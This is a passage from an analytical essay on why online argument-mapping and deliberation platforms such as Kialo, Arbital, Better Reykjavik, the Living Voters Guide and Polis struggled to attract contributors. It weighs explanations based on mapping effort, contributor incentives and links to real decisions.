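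Krauthoff, Meter and Mauve's *Dialog-Based Online Argumentation* describes a May 2017 trial of the system, in which they invited computer science students to discuss how to improve their course and cope with overcrowding. The trial drew 318 visitors, and the 47 who logged in added 255 statements. With no appointed moderators, participants reported problems with one another's statements and voted on what to do, and three matching votes usually settled the matter. They reported 47 statements, including five duplicates. The researchers found no other obvious duplicates and judged that every response users had chosen made sense.

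Splitting statements caused only minor trouble. The researchers had to divide three contributions that contained several points. The program also asked users whether it should split statements containing the word "and", and in six cases users wrongly said yes, which cut a single statement into meaningless halves.

This is the best evidence that software can remove much of the work while keeping the map. It also supports Klein's hope that participants can moderate one another. But Krauthoff and colleagues conceded that the setting was benign, with computer science students discussing their own course. The map was also small. Its 255 statements form 32,385 pairs, about 140 times fewer than the posts in Naples form. Hiding the map also has a drawback. In a survey after the trial, users liked the system overall, but their answers suggested that it was not always easy to keep track of where they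 were in the discussion.

In BCause, Anastasiou and De Liddo kept the issues, positions and arguments of IBIS but let people reply directly to one another, as on a forum. They compared four versions in an experiment with 216 paid participants, in groups of 18. One was a plain chronological chat, and another added the IBIS structure. The other two also asked people how strongly they agreed with a position and what they thought of it, and one of these included the reply button. Each participant had to make at least two contributions.

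Afterwards, participants answered 20 questions, including whether the platform was confusing or mentally taxing. None of the differences between the four versions was statistically significant, which Anastasiou and De Liddo took as a promising sign that the structure had not overloaded people. But with only 54 people per version and a strict threshold for significance, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Each discussion also began with only six posts, so participants had little to search through before placing their own.

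None of these trials shows that a lighter structure attracts more people. About 15% of visitors logged in to D-BAS, and about 8% of visitors to Socratrees wrote something. On ordinary forums, perhaps 10% of participants contribute more than a little. The comparison is rough, because a visitor is not quite the same as a participant, but it doesn't suggest that these two sites drove away unusually many people or that making the work easier brought in many more.

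### Agreeing where things belong

Klein wrote in his slides that "Unbundling and typing is easy" but "Taxonomizing is a skilled art". Typing means labelling each point by type, and taxonomizing means deciding where it belongs. The trials largely support his claim. In Naples, a wrong label was a typical mistake but took only a moment to correct. In Düsseldorf, three of more than 200 contributions had to be split by hand. Placement caused little trouble in Düsseldorf, where the program handled it.

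*Effects of Moderation and Opinion Heterogeneity on Attitude towards the Online Deliberation Experience* (2019) describes a platform whose designers divided the work in the same way. They thought posting on the Deliberatorium was counter-intuitive, but still had users label each post as an issue, an idea, an agreement or a disagreement. They did not let users arrange the posts on the map. Moderators arranged them in heavily moderated discussions, and the software generated the map automatically in the others.

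Splitting and labelling are easier than placing a point, partly because contributors can usually do them by looking at their own words. To place a point well, they have to predict where other people will look for it. A reader of Klein's entry on the Management Innovation eXchange suggested comparing two maps of a debate on climate change. One would sort responses by who acts, such as governments, businesses and individuals, and the other by type of product, such as food or industrial goods. A proposal that supermarkets should sell less beef would go under businesses on the first map and under food on the second. Both places are reasonable, and even more skilled contributors might disagree about which to use.

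Jeuris found that users could put a correct link in the wrong debate. For example, they added points about second-hand smoke to a debate on whether governments should ban smoking, when those points were more relevant to whether governments should ban it in public places. Socratrees also let users argue about whether one statement really supported another. This was even harder, because they had to keep track of three statements and two links at once, which Jeuris called confusing and particularly error-prone.

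Klein considered several ways of getting people to agree on where contributions belong on the map. The platform could show busy branches in larger type, so that contributors would gather there and abandon rival branches on the same subject. Moderators could pick out good comments and place them on the map. Or a few experts could outline the main issues before the debate opened, for the crowd to fill in and change where necessary.

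A skeleton probably takes the least work of these, since a few people can draw it once and everyone then has the same places to look. But those few people can also decide what the debate is about before it begins. If they start with "How should Italy increase its use of biofuels?", someone who thinks Italy should not use biofuels at all has no obvious place to say so. Contributors may be free to add a better question, but they would have to notice that it was missing and then persuade others to move their points under it.

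## The view that contributors had too little to gain

Even someone who could map a comment in seconds would need a reason to do it. Readers gain the most from an argument map, because each point appears only once and where they would look for it, but contributors have to do the work before most of those readers arrive. In 2007, Klein called this a central problem of argumentation systems. If it is the main reason the platforms stayed small, rewarding contributors would have helped more than making mapping easier.

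### Who does the work and who benefits

Jonathan Grudin, who worked at MCC, the research consortium where Jeff Conklin built gIBIS, made this argument about group software in general. In *Why CSCW Applications Fail* (Grudin, 1988), he asked why companies kept losing money on programs for computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW). One of his answers was that these programs often required extra work from people who got no direct benefit from it.

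His main example was automatic meeting scheduling. A manager listed the people who should attend, and the program searched their electronic calendars for a time when everyone was free. This only worked if everyone kept an electronic calendar. Managers often had secretaries who kept theirs, but few of their subordinates bothered. The program treated an empty calendar as free time and scheduled meetings that clashed with other commitments. The feature went unused because the manager would have benefited while the subordinates did the extra work.

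Voice comments on documents had a similar problem. They were quick to record, but slow to listen to and hard to search. Forum posts also leave most of the work to readers, who can skip whatever they like without stopping the discussion. Most of the work of making a map falls to its writers, and without that work there is no map.

Grudin doubted that people would do enough of the extra work voluntarily. He thought the best remedy was to make sure everyone benefited directly from using the program, and to cut the extra work or reward people for doing it.

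Grudin's 1994 article *Groupware and Social Dynamics* added that a program could fail even if everyone shared the work and the benefits equally. It drew on Markus and Connolly's model of a database that people update voluntarily. As long as others keep the database up to date, each person does best by reading it and adding nothing, but if everyone does this, there is nothing to read. The article also described a management group that considered using an issue-based information system. The group dropped the plan because its manager wanted it to project a strong consensus, and a permanent record of opposing positions was politically unacceptable. The system would have left the manager worse off, even though it needed the manager's cooperation.

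Grudin was writing about offices, and his argument applies only partly to public platforms. Subordinates may not care whether a manager's meeting is easy to schedule, while people who map a debate on carbon taxes probably care about the issue. But a public platform can't require anyone to map, whereas a manager can order people to keep a calendar.

### When a contribution is worth the effort

The argument can be put as a rule. A person contributes if

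r + pv > c,

where r is the private reward, such as enjoyment or praise, p is the chance that the contribution influences the outcome, v is how much that influence is worth to the contributor, and c is the effort.

To take an invented example, suppose a woman objects to a carbon tax, and mapping her objection would take ten minutes of her free time. She would give up about two minutes for the satisfaction of seeing it on the map. She would give up 20 hours, or 1,200 minutes, to stop the tax, but she thinks her objection has only one chance in 1,000 of doing so, which makes that chance worth 1.2 minutes to her. Her total gain is about 3.2 minutes, well short of the ten that mapping would take, so she doesn't contribute.

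If a forum comment takes a contributor one minute to write and she values the replies at three minutes of her time, she posts it even when she thinks it has no chance of influencing anyone.

Even if better software halved the time mapping takes to five minutes, she still wouldn't contribute. This could be why the lighter designs of Socratrees and D-BAS did not obviously bring in more people. She would contribute if she thought she had a one in 140 chance of stopping the tax. That chance depends on whether anyone with power reads the map.

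The rule leaves out the benefit to readers. If 500 people each save two minutes because her objection is easy to find, her ten minutes of work save them 1,000 minutes in total. The map would be well worth building for the group, but she would still have no reason to add to it unless she cared about those readers or they could reward her.

### What a writer gives up

Forum users get several rewards for their writing that they would lose on an argument map. On a forum for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, a supporter of argument mapping asked why people who often read long, careful arguments showed so little interest in tools such as Kialo. Someone who had tried Kialo answered that mapping was bad for politics and for building a career, because a writer could not slant the discussion and got little credit for highlighting or restating a point already on the map.

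An essay against cap and trade can open with the worst example from Europe, deal with the best counter-argument in half a sentence, and build to a conclusion. Unbundling splits the essay into separate points, with the strongest replies directly beneath them. Even if every point is right, the author may lose what made the essay persuasive and the credit for writing it.

A forum user who skillfully restates a point may also get more praise than the person who first made it, but on Kialo an editor can mark the restatement as a repeat. The last person to post before a forum thread goes quiet can feel that they won, while on a map an opponent can add a con years later.

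Contributors to a map also have a smaller audience. A forum reply is addressed to somebody, and others following the thread will probably see it. A point several levels down a map may have no readers. The Kialo user complained that mapping sites attracted so few people that even excellent work would go unappreciated. Kialo's average of 1.4 votes per claim suggests that many contributors get little response.

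Designers can't easily restore these rewards, because most of them come from behavior that maps are supposed to prevent. For example, Klein wanted to stop noisy people from dominating a discussion by repeating themselves, but some of those people presumably enjoyed dominating it.

Others on the same forum had different explanations. One thought most people hadn't heard of argument mapping. Another said that rationalists, a related community interested in better reasoning, already used a similar method called double crux, in which two people look for the point their disagreement depends on. These are a few individuals' opinions, so they don't settle whether credit was the main problem.

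In *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work*, a May 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander goes further and argues that hardly anyone goes online wanting to argue. He thinks people share a link that embarrasses the other side, the other side gets angry, and an unplanned argument may follow. He likes writing posts that say he is right, but finds it frustrating to answer people who disagree. He would answer them in a more finicky format only if it convinced people more efficiently, and he thinks mapping convinces them less efficiently. The closest thing to a success he could name was r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to change their minds. The forum suggests that some people do want to argue, at least if they can write normally.

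Jamie Joyce, who runs the Society Library, a nonprofit that makes large argument maps, replied that Alexander had the wrong users in mind. In *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work*, which the AI model Claude rewrote in Alexander's style, Joyce argues that maps are for people outside the argument, such as a council member who has to vote tomorrow or a citizen who hasn't formed an opinion. *Response to Leverage's research report on "argument mapping"* similarly criticizes an earlier study of mapping for concentrating on whether participants reached consensus and paying little attention to the effect on audiences.

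This is a good answer to the claim that nobody wants maps, but it makes clearer the problem of finding people to build them. The Society Library mapped the debate over Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power plant, by collecting 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence from more than 5,000 references. The research took about 8,000 hours, or more than 80 minutes per entry, and the map was still unfinished when the grant ran out and work stopped. Joyce says the organisation now builds maps ten times the size with the help of AI. If the main users are readers, someone has to pay the people who make the map or reward them in another way.

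### Klein's prediction about large groups

Klein expected contributing to become more rewarding as a platform grew. Research on open-source software and similar projects suggested to him that people contributed mainly for two reasons, which he called "finding your tribe" and "becoming a hero". People found their tribe when their contributions were noticed by others who shared their interests and values. The heroes were the few contributors who did most of the work because they wanted to make a substantial difference.

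Klein thought people in large groups would have two motives for contributing to maps. As a discussion grew, people would repeat one another more, and would be more appreciative of someone who put the main points in order. Contributors would also want their own points on the map because most posts in a huge forum go unread. To help users build a reputation, he gave them home pages listing their contributions and allowed readers to rate each article.

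For example, suppose the woman with the objection to the carbon tax values a minute saved for a stranger at one hundredth of a minute of her own. Each reader who saves two minutes then adds 0.02 minutes to her reward. She was 6.8 minutes short, so she will contribute if she expects more than 340 readers.

There is good evidence that a larger audience can encourage people to contribute. In *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, Zhang and Zhu (2011) studied what happened when the Chinese government blocked Chinese Wikipedia on the mainland. The remaining contributors cut their contributions by 42.8% on average, although economic theory suggested they would do more because fewer others were left to do the work. Zhang and Zhu concluded that contributing brought social benefits that shrank with the group. This supports Klein's account of people's motives, although the contributors were writing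 an encyclopedia and had already chosen to take part.

Klein's prediction has never been fully tested on mapping platforms because no single map is known to have attracted thousands of active contributors. There is some evidence from smaller platforms. The only hero on Socratrees was its founder, Jeuris, though other users wanted a larger community, as Klein would have expected. Kialo has the most users of any mapping platform, but they are spread over thousands of debates, so contributors aren't guaranteed an audience.

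The larger weakness is that Klein's prediction explains why a big platform might keep growing, but not how a small one becomes big, which is often called the cold-start problem. In the example, the map becomes worth adding to at about 340 readers, but the first contributors have almost no readers and may leave before more arrive. Klein knew that a site that looked inactive would quickly put people off, and planned to thank newcomers by email and highlight new content. Newcomers may like these gestures, but they do little to make up for the lack of readers.

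Grudin described a company whose voice messaging system failed at first because people left messages for colleagues who never checked them. It succeeded after management forced people to use it by removing the receptionists who had been taking messages. Teachers can also require students to use a tool, which helps explain why mapping spread in schools, but users of a public platform can always go back to a forum.

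Alexander thinks debate sites are especially hard to start, because an argument needs two compatible people who are available at about the same time. This is less of a problem for argument maps, because someone can object months after the original point was made, and one person can enter the arguments for both sides. A map still needs enough readers to make contributing worthwhile.

### Arbital

Arbital, a website for explanations and debate, struggled to find either writers or readers. *Arbital postmortem* (Andreev, 2018), written by the site's co-founder, explains why. In 2014 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, proposed to Andreev that they build software to map knowledge. Andreev looked into earlier projects, found that basically all of them were dead, and turned him down. He changed his mind in January 2015, largely because he trusted Yudkowsky's judgment.

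Arbital's team planned to solve five problems, roughly in this order: explanations, debate, notifications, ratings, and karma (a score for each user). The site was meant to be a better Wikipedia, in which each page explained one concept and the software ordered the pages to suit what the reader already knew. In 2016 the team concentrated on mathematics. People said they wanted such a site, but Andreev took some time to realise that they wanted to read the explanations and that almost nobody would write them. At its height, Arbital had about a dozen regular writers and between 50 and 200 readers a day, most of whom arrived from an older guide by Yudkowsky. The team also admitted in *What's up with Arbital?* that it could not find enough people who would take the time to write good explanations.

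After raising $300,000, the Arbital team turned to debate. Each claim had its own page, where users could say how likely they thought it was or how strongly they agreed, and bloggers could use the same claim in different posts. This made Arbital close to an argument map, though it relied more on ordinary blog posts. The team hoped that rationalists would use it. Andreev found that nearly all of them wanted better online debate, but "almost nobody was willing to put in any kind of work", especially if their names weren't attached to it. He saw the same reluctance in himself, and thought that most people with 15 minutes to spare would rather spend them on Facebook than on linking claims to a blog post.

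Andreev then decided to build a better tool for something people already did. He emailed more than 100 mathematics bloggers about moving to Arbital, and many replied enthusiastically. But he burned out before finishing the new version and shut down the company. LessWrong, a forum popular with rationalists, imported Arbital's content in 2025.

This is probably the clearest description of the incentive problem by someone who tried to solve it, but Arbital had many other problems. The team spent months on features that hardly anyone used, and often had to wait for Yudkowsky to make decisions. Nobody on the team had experience recruiting users. In his reply to the post-mortem, Yudkowsky said his design had included incentives for writers, but the team ran out of time to build them. Ratings and karma came at the end of the plan, so volunteers had to write the content before the site offered them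 much reward.

### Why Wikipedia and Stack Overflow grew

In the comments on *Arbital postmortem*, someone the team had asked to write about mathematics explained why they never did. They found it almost too easy to write for the question-and-answer site Math.StackExchange, where they could address one person's particular confusion and soon receive thanks and votes. On Arbital, they would have had to choose a topic, imagine the reader, and fit the explanation into a sequence with other people's pages, which might be unclear or take a different approach. Adding to an argument map can be unappealing for the same reason, because a point has to make sense under someone else's wording.

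Stack Overflow also showed a reputation score next to each user's name, so an expert in one programming language still had some standing when asking about another. Many readers arrived from search engines with a problem to solve, so a useful answer could keep earning votes for years without the writer having to persuade anyone to visit the site.

Wikipedia fits the incentive explanation less neatly, because it succeeded without bylines. The writer who liked Math.StackExchange had never been drawn to Wikipedia because it offered neither credit nor a clear idea of who was being helped. In the same comments, an early administrator of the Czech Wikipedia gave a plausible explanation of why others contributed. He wrote that a dedicated community did most of the work, and that its members saw and improved one another's edits. Good editors gained respect, responsibilities and power, including some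 influence over what people found when they searched Google. They could do without public credit because the colleagues they cared about knew what they had done.

Wikipedia was also easy to join. The Signpost (2020), the site's community newspaper, reports that some early scholars attributed Wikipedia's growth to this openness and to its lack of formal rules. Editors added many of its rules later. On the Deliberatorium, new users had to follow the map's rules from their first post, before they had any attachment to the community.

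*Almost Wikipedia* (Hill, 2013) compared eight early online encyclopedias through 11 interviews, mainly with their founders. Nieman Lab reports that Hill thought Wikipedia attracted contributors partly because it was built around a familiar product. Newcomers already knew what an encyclopedia was, so they could picture a finished article and see what was missing. Few people have seen a finished argument map. A short article on a village is also useful even when the rest of the encyclopedia is empty, while a map that shows only one side of a debate may be worse than no map.

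Joyce cites Wikipedia as evidence that volunteers can build a large, structured account of contested claims. Wikipedia shows that they sometimes can, but the seven encyclopedias before it never grew to anything like its size. If each of the five public mapping platforms that stayed open for years had the same one-in-eight chance of taking off, the chance that all five would fail is (7/8)^5, or about 51%. Eight encyclopedias are too few to give a reliable rate, but the calculation suggests that the five failures are weak evidence that mapping platforms are harder to grow than other volunteer projects.

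It is unclear whether points or prizes would have helped. Klein's 2007 paper describes home pages and ratings but doesn't measure whether they led anyone to contribute more. Climate CoLab's prize was for its contests, not for mapping, so it doesn't settle the question either. The reports on the Naples, Düsseldorf and Socratrees trials don't compare people who received a reward with people who didn't.

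## The view that the maps were not connected to decisions

According to the institutional explanation, most mapping platforms stayed small because nobody with authority promised to read the maps and act on them, so contributors had good reason to think their work would change nothing. The woman who objected to the carbon tax would have mapped her objection if she had about one chance in 140 of stopping the tax. Better software can't give her that chance, but someone with power over the tax can by making such a promise.

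Klein similarly told King that, in his experience, the most important incentive to take part was a connection to a real decision, which matched what other developers had seen. A city council's promise to read a map could also ease the cold-start problem, because even the first contributor would have an important reader. *Listen to the people*, an article from the European city network Eurocities, argues that people use Reykjavík's site because they get feedback and can see how their ideas shape the city.

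### Why good deliberations often change nothing

Officials' promises also seem to affect what happens after people take part. In *What Makes Deliberative Democracy Actually Move Policy*, Leighninger (2026) looked back on more than three decades of citizens' assemblies, participatory budgeting (in which residents decide how to spend some public money) and similar processes. He wrote that even very well-run processes often produced sensible proposals that came to nothing, while some simpler ones changed policy. Officials tended to follow through more when they had committed themselves beforehand, for example by pledging to put the recommendations to a vote or to reply publicly by a certain date.

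Leighninger gave several other reasons why good recommendations fail, none of which a better argument map would fix. Elected officials answer to the whole electorate, so a small panel may have little influence unless many other residents follow its work. Citizens can work out what they think in a few months, but a large policy can take years, and the political pressure may be gone by then. Large, contested questions also meet more resistance than narrow ones about how to carry out a policy.

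Leighninger was summarising comparisons of cases, and he warned that a prior commitment does not always help. Officials may also be most willing to commit in advance when they already want to do what they expect the public to recommend. Commitments would then be correlated with policy changes without causing them.

### Better Reykjavik

Reykjavík tried for more than a decade to connect online debate to decisions. Iceland's banks collapsed in October 2008, and many people lost trust in the country's institutions. In May 2010, shortly before the city elections, Róbert Bjarnason and Gunnar Grímsson opened a site called Shadow City, with a section for each of the eight parties. They later described it in a case study written with Joerger, *Better Reykjavik* (2019). Most parties made little or no use of their sections. The Best Party, led by the comedian Jón Gnarr, encouraged supporters to help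 set its programme on the site, and about 1,400 people took part.

All eight parties had the same software at the same time, so it can't explain the difference. The invitation to shape a party's programme probably explains some of it, though supporters of a comedian's new party may have been unusually keen to try something different. The Best Party won, Gnarr became mayor, and the city officially launched the site as Better Reykjavik in October 2011.

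Anyone can propose an idea on Better Reykjavik, support or oppose it, and add points for or against it. Users vote on the points, and the software lists the most popular ones on each side. This is much simpler than an IBIS map, because users choose one of 13 subject categories for an idea instead of placing it under a shared question. Each month, the five most popular ideas and the top idea in each category went to council committees. City staff looked into each idea and usually recommended a decision, and the site published the committee's decision. The city had promised only to consider these ideas.

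An institute at the University of Iceland audited the results for the city in Stofnun stjórnsýslufræða og stjórnmála við HÍ's *Betri Reykjavík Betri hverfi* (2016). Users submitted 2,990 ideas between October 2011 and November 2015. The city considered 709 and approved 220, which was 31% of those it considered and 7% of the total. It rejected 155, sent another 155 through other procedures and had yet to decide on 209. (These outcomes add up to 739, so the city may have counted some ideas twice.)

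An idea therefore had about a 1 in 14 chance of approval, ten times the chance the woman needed for her objection to be worth mapping. The comparison favors the site, because most people would care less about getting a new basketball court than about stopping a tax, and the city might have carried out some of the ideas anyway.

It is harder to tell how many people took part. The Council of Europe's *Better Reykjavík* puts the number at more than 70,000, in a city of 120,000, but counts only 20,000 registered users. Anyone in the world could register, and could do so more than once. In a 2015 survey for the audit, about a fifth of residents said they had used the site or its budget vote. Users were more likely to be university-educated, well paid and middle-aged, and the auditors concluded that the site had mainly given people who were already active another way to take part. Even in 2009,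 26% of people in Iceland's larger municipalities had tried to influence local affairs through online discussions.

Bjarnason estimated in 2018 that 5,000 to 6,000 people a year took part directly. That is many for a mapping platform, but they argued little. Each idea received an average of about two points for or against, calculated from the Council of Europe's figures, while Kialo has about 40 claims per debate. City staff did not join the discussions and councillors seldom did, so residents were mostly talking to one another.

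Residents argued more in 2017, when the city asked them to help write its education policy. Bjarnason and colleagues report almost 200 ideas and thousands of points, or at least ten points per idea. Perhaps people had more to say because the city asked them about a broad policy instead of waiting for them to suggest small improvements.

### The limits of a promise to listen

Better Reykjavik ranked ideas and arguments without moderators, but the promise to consider ideas created work for officials. Some told the auditors that they had to spend time assessing ideas that would obviously never be carried out. By 2019, the committee for the environment and planning was receiving so many ideas that it needed more staff.

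The committees received at most 18 ideas a month, or 216 a year, which kept this work from growing in proportion to the number of users. But the limit also meant that each idea's chances of being considered fell as the site grew. The city could consider at most 22% of 1,000 ideas a year, roughly the number the site was getting by 2018, and only 2% of 10,000. A promise to listen may therefore attract people to a small platform but become less attractive as more people join.

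The city made a stronger promise in My Neighbourhood, a yearly participatory budget. Residents proposed small projects, such as improvements for pedestrians and cyclists. They debated the proposals on the same site and chose among them in a binding vote. The budget began at 300 million krónur a year, about 0.35% of the city's spending in 2015. Turnout was between 5.7% and 8.1% in the first four votes and reached 12.5% in 2018.

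The binding vote seems to have mattered more than the debate. In 2009, before Better Reykjavik existed, the city held a similar binding vote with a turnout of 6.2%. Average turnout for 2012 to 2015 was 6.9%, so adding an online debate with pros and cons brought in few extra voters, if any.

My Neighbourhood clearly had results. According to the City of Reykjavík's *Thanks for voting in My Neighborhood* (2023), the city had carried out 898 projects and residents had just chosen 62 more. (Bjarnason and colleagues had put the number at over 7,600 in 2019, which is almost certainly a mistake, since users had submitted only about 8,900 proposals of any kind.)

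The city stopped the vote anyway. Guðjónsdóttir's *Lýðræðisverkefni*, a city official's slides, attributes this to a steering group's decision in spring 2024. The reason is unclear, and the software was still available. *My Neighbourhood* (2024), by Citizens Foundation, the nonprofit that makes the software, said the vote might restart.

In June 2025 the council instead agreed to turn My Neighbourhood into an event where residents and city experts would meet to work out solutions. The proposal, Borgarstjórn Reykjavíkur's *Tillaga borgarfulltrúa* (2025), stressed that consultation results should reach decision-makers and that participants should hear what came of them. This suggests that councillors did not take either for granted, almost 14 years after Better Reykjavik launched.

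The software, Your Priorities, has remained in use after the vote it supported. Your Priorities' *Betri Reykjavík* lists the Scottish Parliament among the software's users and reports that seven citizen proposals from an Estonian people's assembly became law.

### The Living Voters Guide

Users of the Living Voters Guide were about to make the decision themselves, so it did not need a promise from officials. Researchers at the University of Washington and Seattle CityClub, a nonpartisan civic organisation, launched it in September 2010 to help voters decide on nine state ballot measures, including one that would have introduced an income tax on high earners.

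The guide ran on ConsiderIt, which Kriplean, Morgan and colleagues designed and describe in *Supporting Reflective Public Thought with ConsiderIt*. A voter moved a slider between support and opposition, then listed pros and cons by picking other people's points or writing new ones. Each new point had to fit into 140 characters, with room for a longer explanation, but voters didn't have to place it on a map. They could then see which points mattered most to people at each of seven positions, from strong support to strong opposition.

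ConsiderIt's ranking was an early form of bridging, which favours statements with support across groups that usually disagree. For each level of support s, the software calculated α_s, the number of people at that level who picked a point divided by the number who had seen it. It then turned these rates into shares of their total, p_s = α_s / Σα_i, and scored the point's "diverse appeal" across n levels as

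e = −Σ p_s log_n p_s.

The score is 1 if people at every level are equally likely to pick the point, and 0 if only people at one level pick it. With two groups, a point picked by 60% of supporters and 10% of opponents would score about 0.59. The software gave equal weight to a point's rank on this score, its rank by the share of viewers who picked it, and its rank by the number who picked it. A campaign would have found it hard to push a point to the top with only its own supporters, though the designers did not test this.

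The guide had 8,813 visitors in the six weeks before the election. Of these, 468 took a position on at least one measure, and 147 wrote a total of 344 points. Only 1.7% of visitors wrote anything, compared with about 8% on Socratrees, though reading the guide before voting was also a good way to use it. There were 38 points per measure on average, close to Kialo's average for a debate. Of the 678 lists with at least one point, 41% included both pros and cons, but there was no comparison group to show whether the design was responsible.

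The guide lasted for several elections. According to the University of Washington's *Living Voters Guide adds fact checking by Seattle librarians for 2012 election* (2012), it had won a regional award and added a California edition by its third year. But King found it was no longer active in 2018. Voters still had ballot measures to decide, so it can't have closed for lack of a decision. ConsiderIt survived as a service with free and paid versions, which other organisations used for their own discussions.

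*Can Voters Trust Each Other* (Gastil, 2022) drew on the guide in proposing an online version of the Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review. In that review, a small panel of citizens studies a ballot measure and writes a statement for other voters, with key findings and the best arguments on each side. Gastil wanted to produce the same information without the expense of convening a panel.

Leighninger used the Oregon review as an example of a process embedded in the political system, so that people come to expect it. He cited a long-term study in which voters who only knew about the panels' work changed their sense of how much political influence they had. The study is evidence that a regular process can affect people who never take part in it, but not that it changes policy.

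### Is a link to a decision necessary or sufficient?

TruthMapping and Kialo survived for years without a link to decisions, but TruthMapping stayed small, and many of Kialo's users may be students who have to take part. Wikipedia is a better example of a large crowd building something together without deciding anything, though its contributors were writing an encyclopedia rather than mapping arguments.

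Institutional involvement isn't enough either. Parmenides was designed for governments to consult the public but hosted only a few debates, and Debategraph had famous clients but did not become a busy public site. These are fairly weak counterexamples, because an institution can try a platform without promising to use the results. My Neighbourhood is a stronger one, because the city stopped it even though its votes were binding and turnout more than doubled between 2014 and 2018.

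Institutions may also be unable to keep their promises. Eric Gordon, who developed @Stake, a card game for public meetings, told King that governments were "surprisingly ineffective" at responding to what people told them. He thought collecting ideas for an organisation that couldn't respond did more harm than good, and asked why cities that were bad at listening to 10 people should be better at listening to 10,000. Travis Kriplean, who developed ConsiderIt, had also seen organisations struggle to give people the feedback they expected.

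A pending decision gives people a reason to contribute to a map, but they have less reason to continue once it is made, even when the institution responds well. For example, there is much less point in adding to a map about a carbon tax after the council has voted on it. *Reason Against the Machine* quotes Leighninger's earlier description of online deliberations as "typically one-off experiments" on a single issue. Better Reykjavik avoided this problem by sending new ideas to the council every month.

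### What else institutions provide

Institutions also bring publicity and money, which most developers lacked. King found that developers often concentrated on making their software work and paid less attention to recruiting users. Shane Greenup, whose program Rbutr linked web pages to rebuttals of them, said his biggest limitation was having no money or way of making any. Like TruthMapping's developer, he could not work on his project full time.

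Reykjavík could do far more publicity. For the 2012 budget vote, it sent every home a brochure listing the projects, advertised on the radio every day of voting week, and made cheap videos with its comedian mayor that spread on Facebook. From 2011 to 2015, the site and the budget vote cost almost 1.3 billion krónur, of which residents allocated about 1.2 billion, leaving nearly 100 million for staff, publicity and running the site. The Living Voters Guide spent much less on publicity. Most of its traffic came from news coverage, and CityClub's reputation helped it reach both liberals and conservatives.

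It is therefore hard to tell how much of the participation came from the link to a decision. TruthMapping might have attracted many more people if every home in a city had received a brochure about it. However, publicity alone doesn't guarantee interest. The city promoted the budget vote much more than the rest of Better Reykjavik, but residents in the 2015 survey knew the two about equally well, and some seemed not to realise they were different.

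### The selection problem

Another difficulty is that institutions may adopt platforms that already work. Suppose developers launch 100 platforms and ten become popular without any help. Cities then adopt only five platforms, all from the popular ten. All five adopted platforms are popular, compared with five of the other 95, so adoption appears to cause popularity even though it had no effect.

Something like this happened in Reykjavík, where about 1,400 people had used the Best Party's section of Shadow City before the city adopted the site. The city's promise can't have attracted them, although the party's invitation may have. King's cases have a similar problem because they were chosen partly for their success. In a fairer test, a city would choose topics at random, promise a response on half of them, and publicize them all equally. If the topics with a promise attracted more contributors,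 the platform's popularity could not explain the difference.

Institutions also choose which questions to hand over, and they tend to pick small ones. My Neighbourhood covered less than half a percent of the city's spending and excluded legally required services. Two points may be enough to debate a basketball court, but Rittel designed IBIS for wicked problems such as where to put a freeway. Reykjavík's successes are good evidence that people will propose and vote on ideas when a city promises to respond, but weak evidence that they would build a large map of a difficult problem. Taiwan's government made firm promises on harder questions, such as how to regulate Uber, but its vTaiwan process used statement voting instead of an argument map.

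## The view that people should vote on statements instead of mapping arguments

Contributors found deciding where a point belonged on the map the hardest part of mapping. Supporters of statement voting think platforms shouldn't have asked people to do this. In their method, participants write short statements and vote on one another's, without replying. A woman who wants a carbon tax but worries about heating bills can express both views with two votes, without having to work out how they are related.

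The best-known site of this kind is Polis, which Colin Megill and a few friends in Seattle began developing in 2012. Governments, journalists and political movements have used it, and the AI company Anthropic used it to collect principles for a language model. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations, nearly all with at least 100 participants. The median participant cast 28 votes in a first session, and the median session lasted just under four minutes, so each vote took roughly eight or nine seconds.

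Polis leaves out replies on purpose. In MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018), Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, argued that trolls have much less reason to post when nobody can answer them. Without replies, moderators also have no threads to keep in order.

### How Polis turns votes into groups

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe the method, which has six steps.

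1. Seeding. The convener, who runs the conversation, writes a prompt and some opening statements. The median convener in Gelauff's data wrote 23.

2. Voting. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit statements of their own, of up to 140 characters.

3. Building a matrix. Each participant gets a row and each statement a column. An agreement counts as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Few people vote on everything, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out participants with fewer than seven votes.

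4. Reducing the dimensions. With 100 statements, each participant's votes are a point in 100 dimensions. Principal component analysis finds the two directions in which the votes vary most, and the software plots everyone on a flat map along those two directions. People who voted alike end up close together.

5. Clustering. The software divides the map into groups of nearby people. It tries two, three, four and five groups, and picks the number that gives the clearest separation.

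6. Scoring. Each statement gets a score for its support across the groups, called group-informed consensus.

The score is a form of bridging. If A people in a group agree with a statement, out of V in the group who voted on it (including those who passed), the software estimates the group's support as

(A + 1) / (V + 2),

and multiplies the estimates for all the groups together. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, by the nonprofit that maintains Polis, explains that the added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody in a group has voted. They also stop one early vote from counting for too much, since a single agreement gives 2/3 instead of 1.

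Suppose 78 supporters of a carbon tax and 18 opponents vote on two statements:

| Statement | Supporters who agree | Opponents who agree | Total support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government should tax carbon | 75 of 78 | 3 of 18 | 81% | 76/80 × 4/20 = 0.19 |
| The government should publish what each policy would cost households | 55 of 78 | 13 of 18 | 71% | 56/80 × 14/20 = 0.49 |

A simple count ranks the tax first, while Polis ranks the statement about costs first. A small group united against a statement can therefore keep it from the top of the list.

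*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying the groups' levels of agreement can favor a statement that most of one group did not agree with. Suppose 60 people agree with a statement, out of one group of 70 and another of 30. If 60% of each group agree, the product is 0.36 (ignoring the added 1 and 2). If everyone in the small group agrees but only 30 of the 70 in the large one do, the product rises to 0.43. Remesh, a similar platform, avoids this by using the level of agreement in the group that supports the statement least.

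### Uber and the rise of vTaiwan

In 2014, students in Taiwan's Sunflower Movement occupied the parliament to protest a trade agreement with China. The government then asked g0v, a community of volunteer programmers, to build a platform for consulting the public. The volunteers built vTaiwan, which combined Polis with face-to-face meetings.

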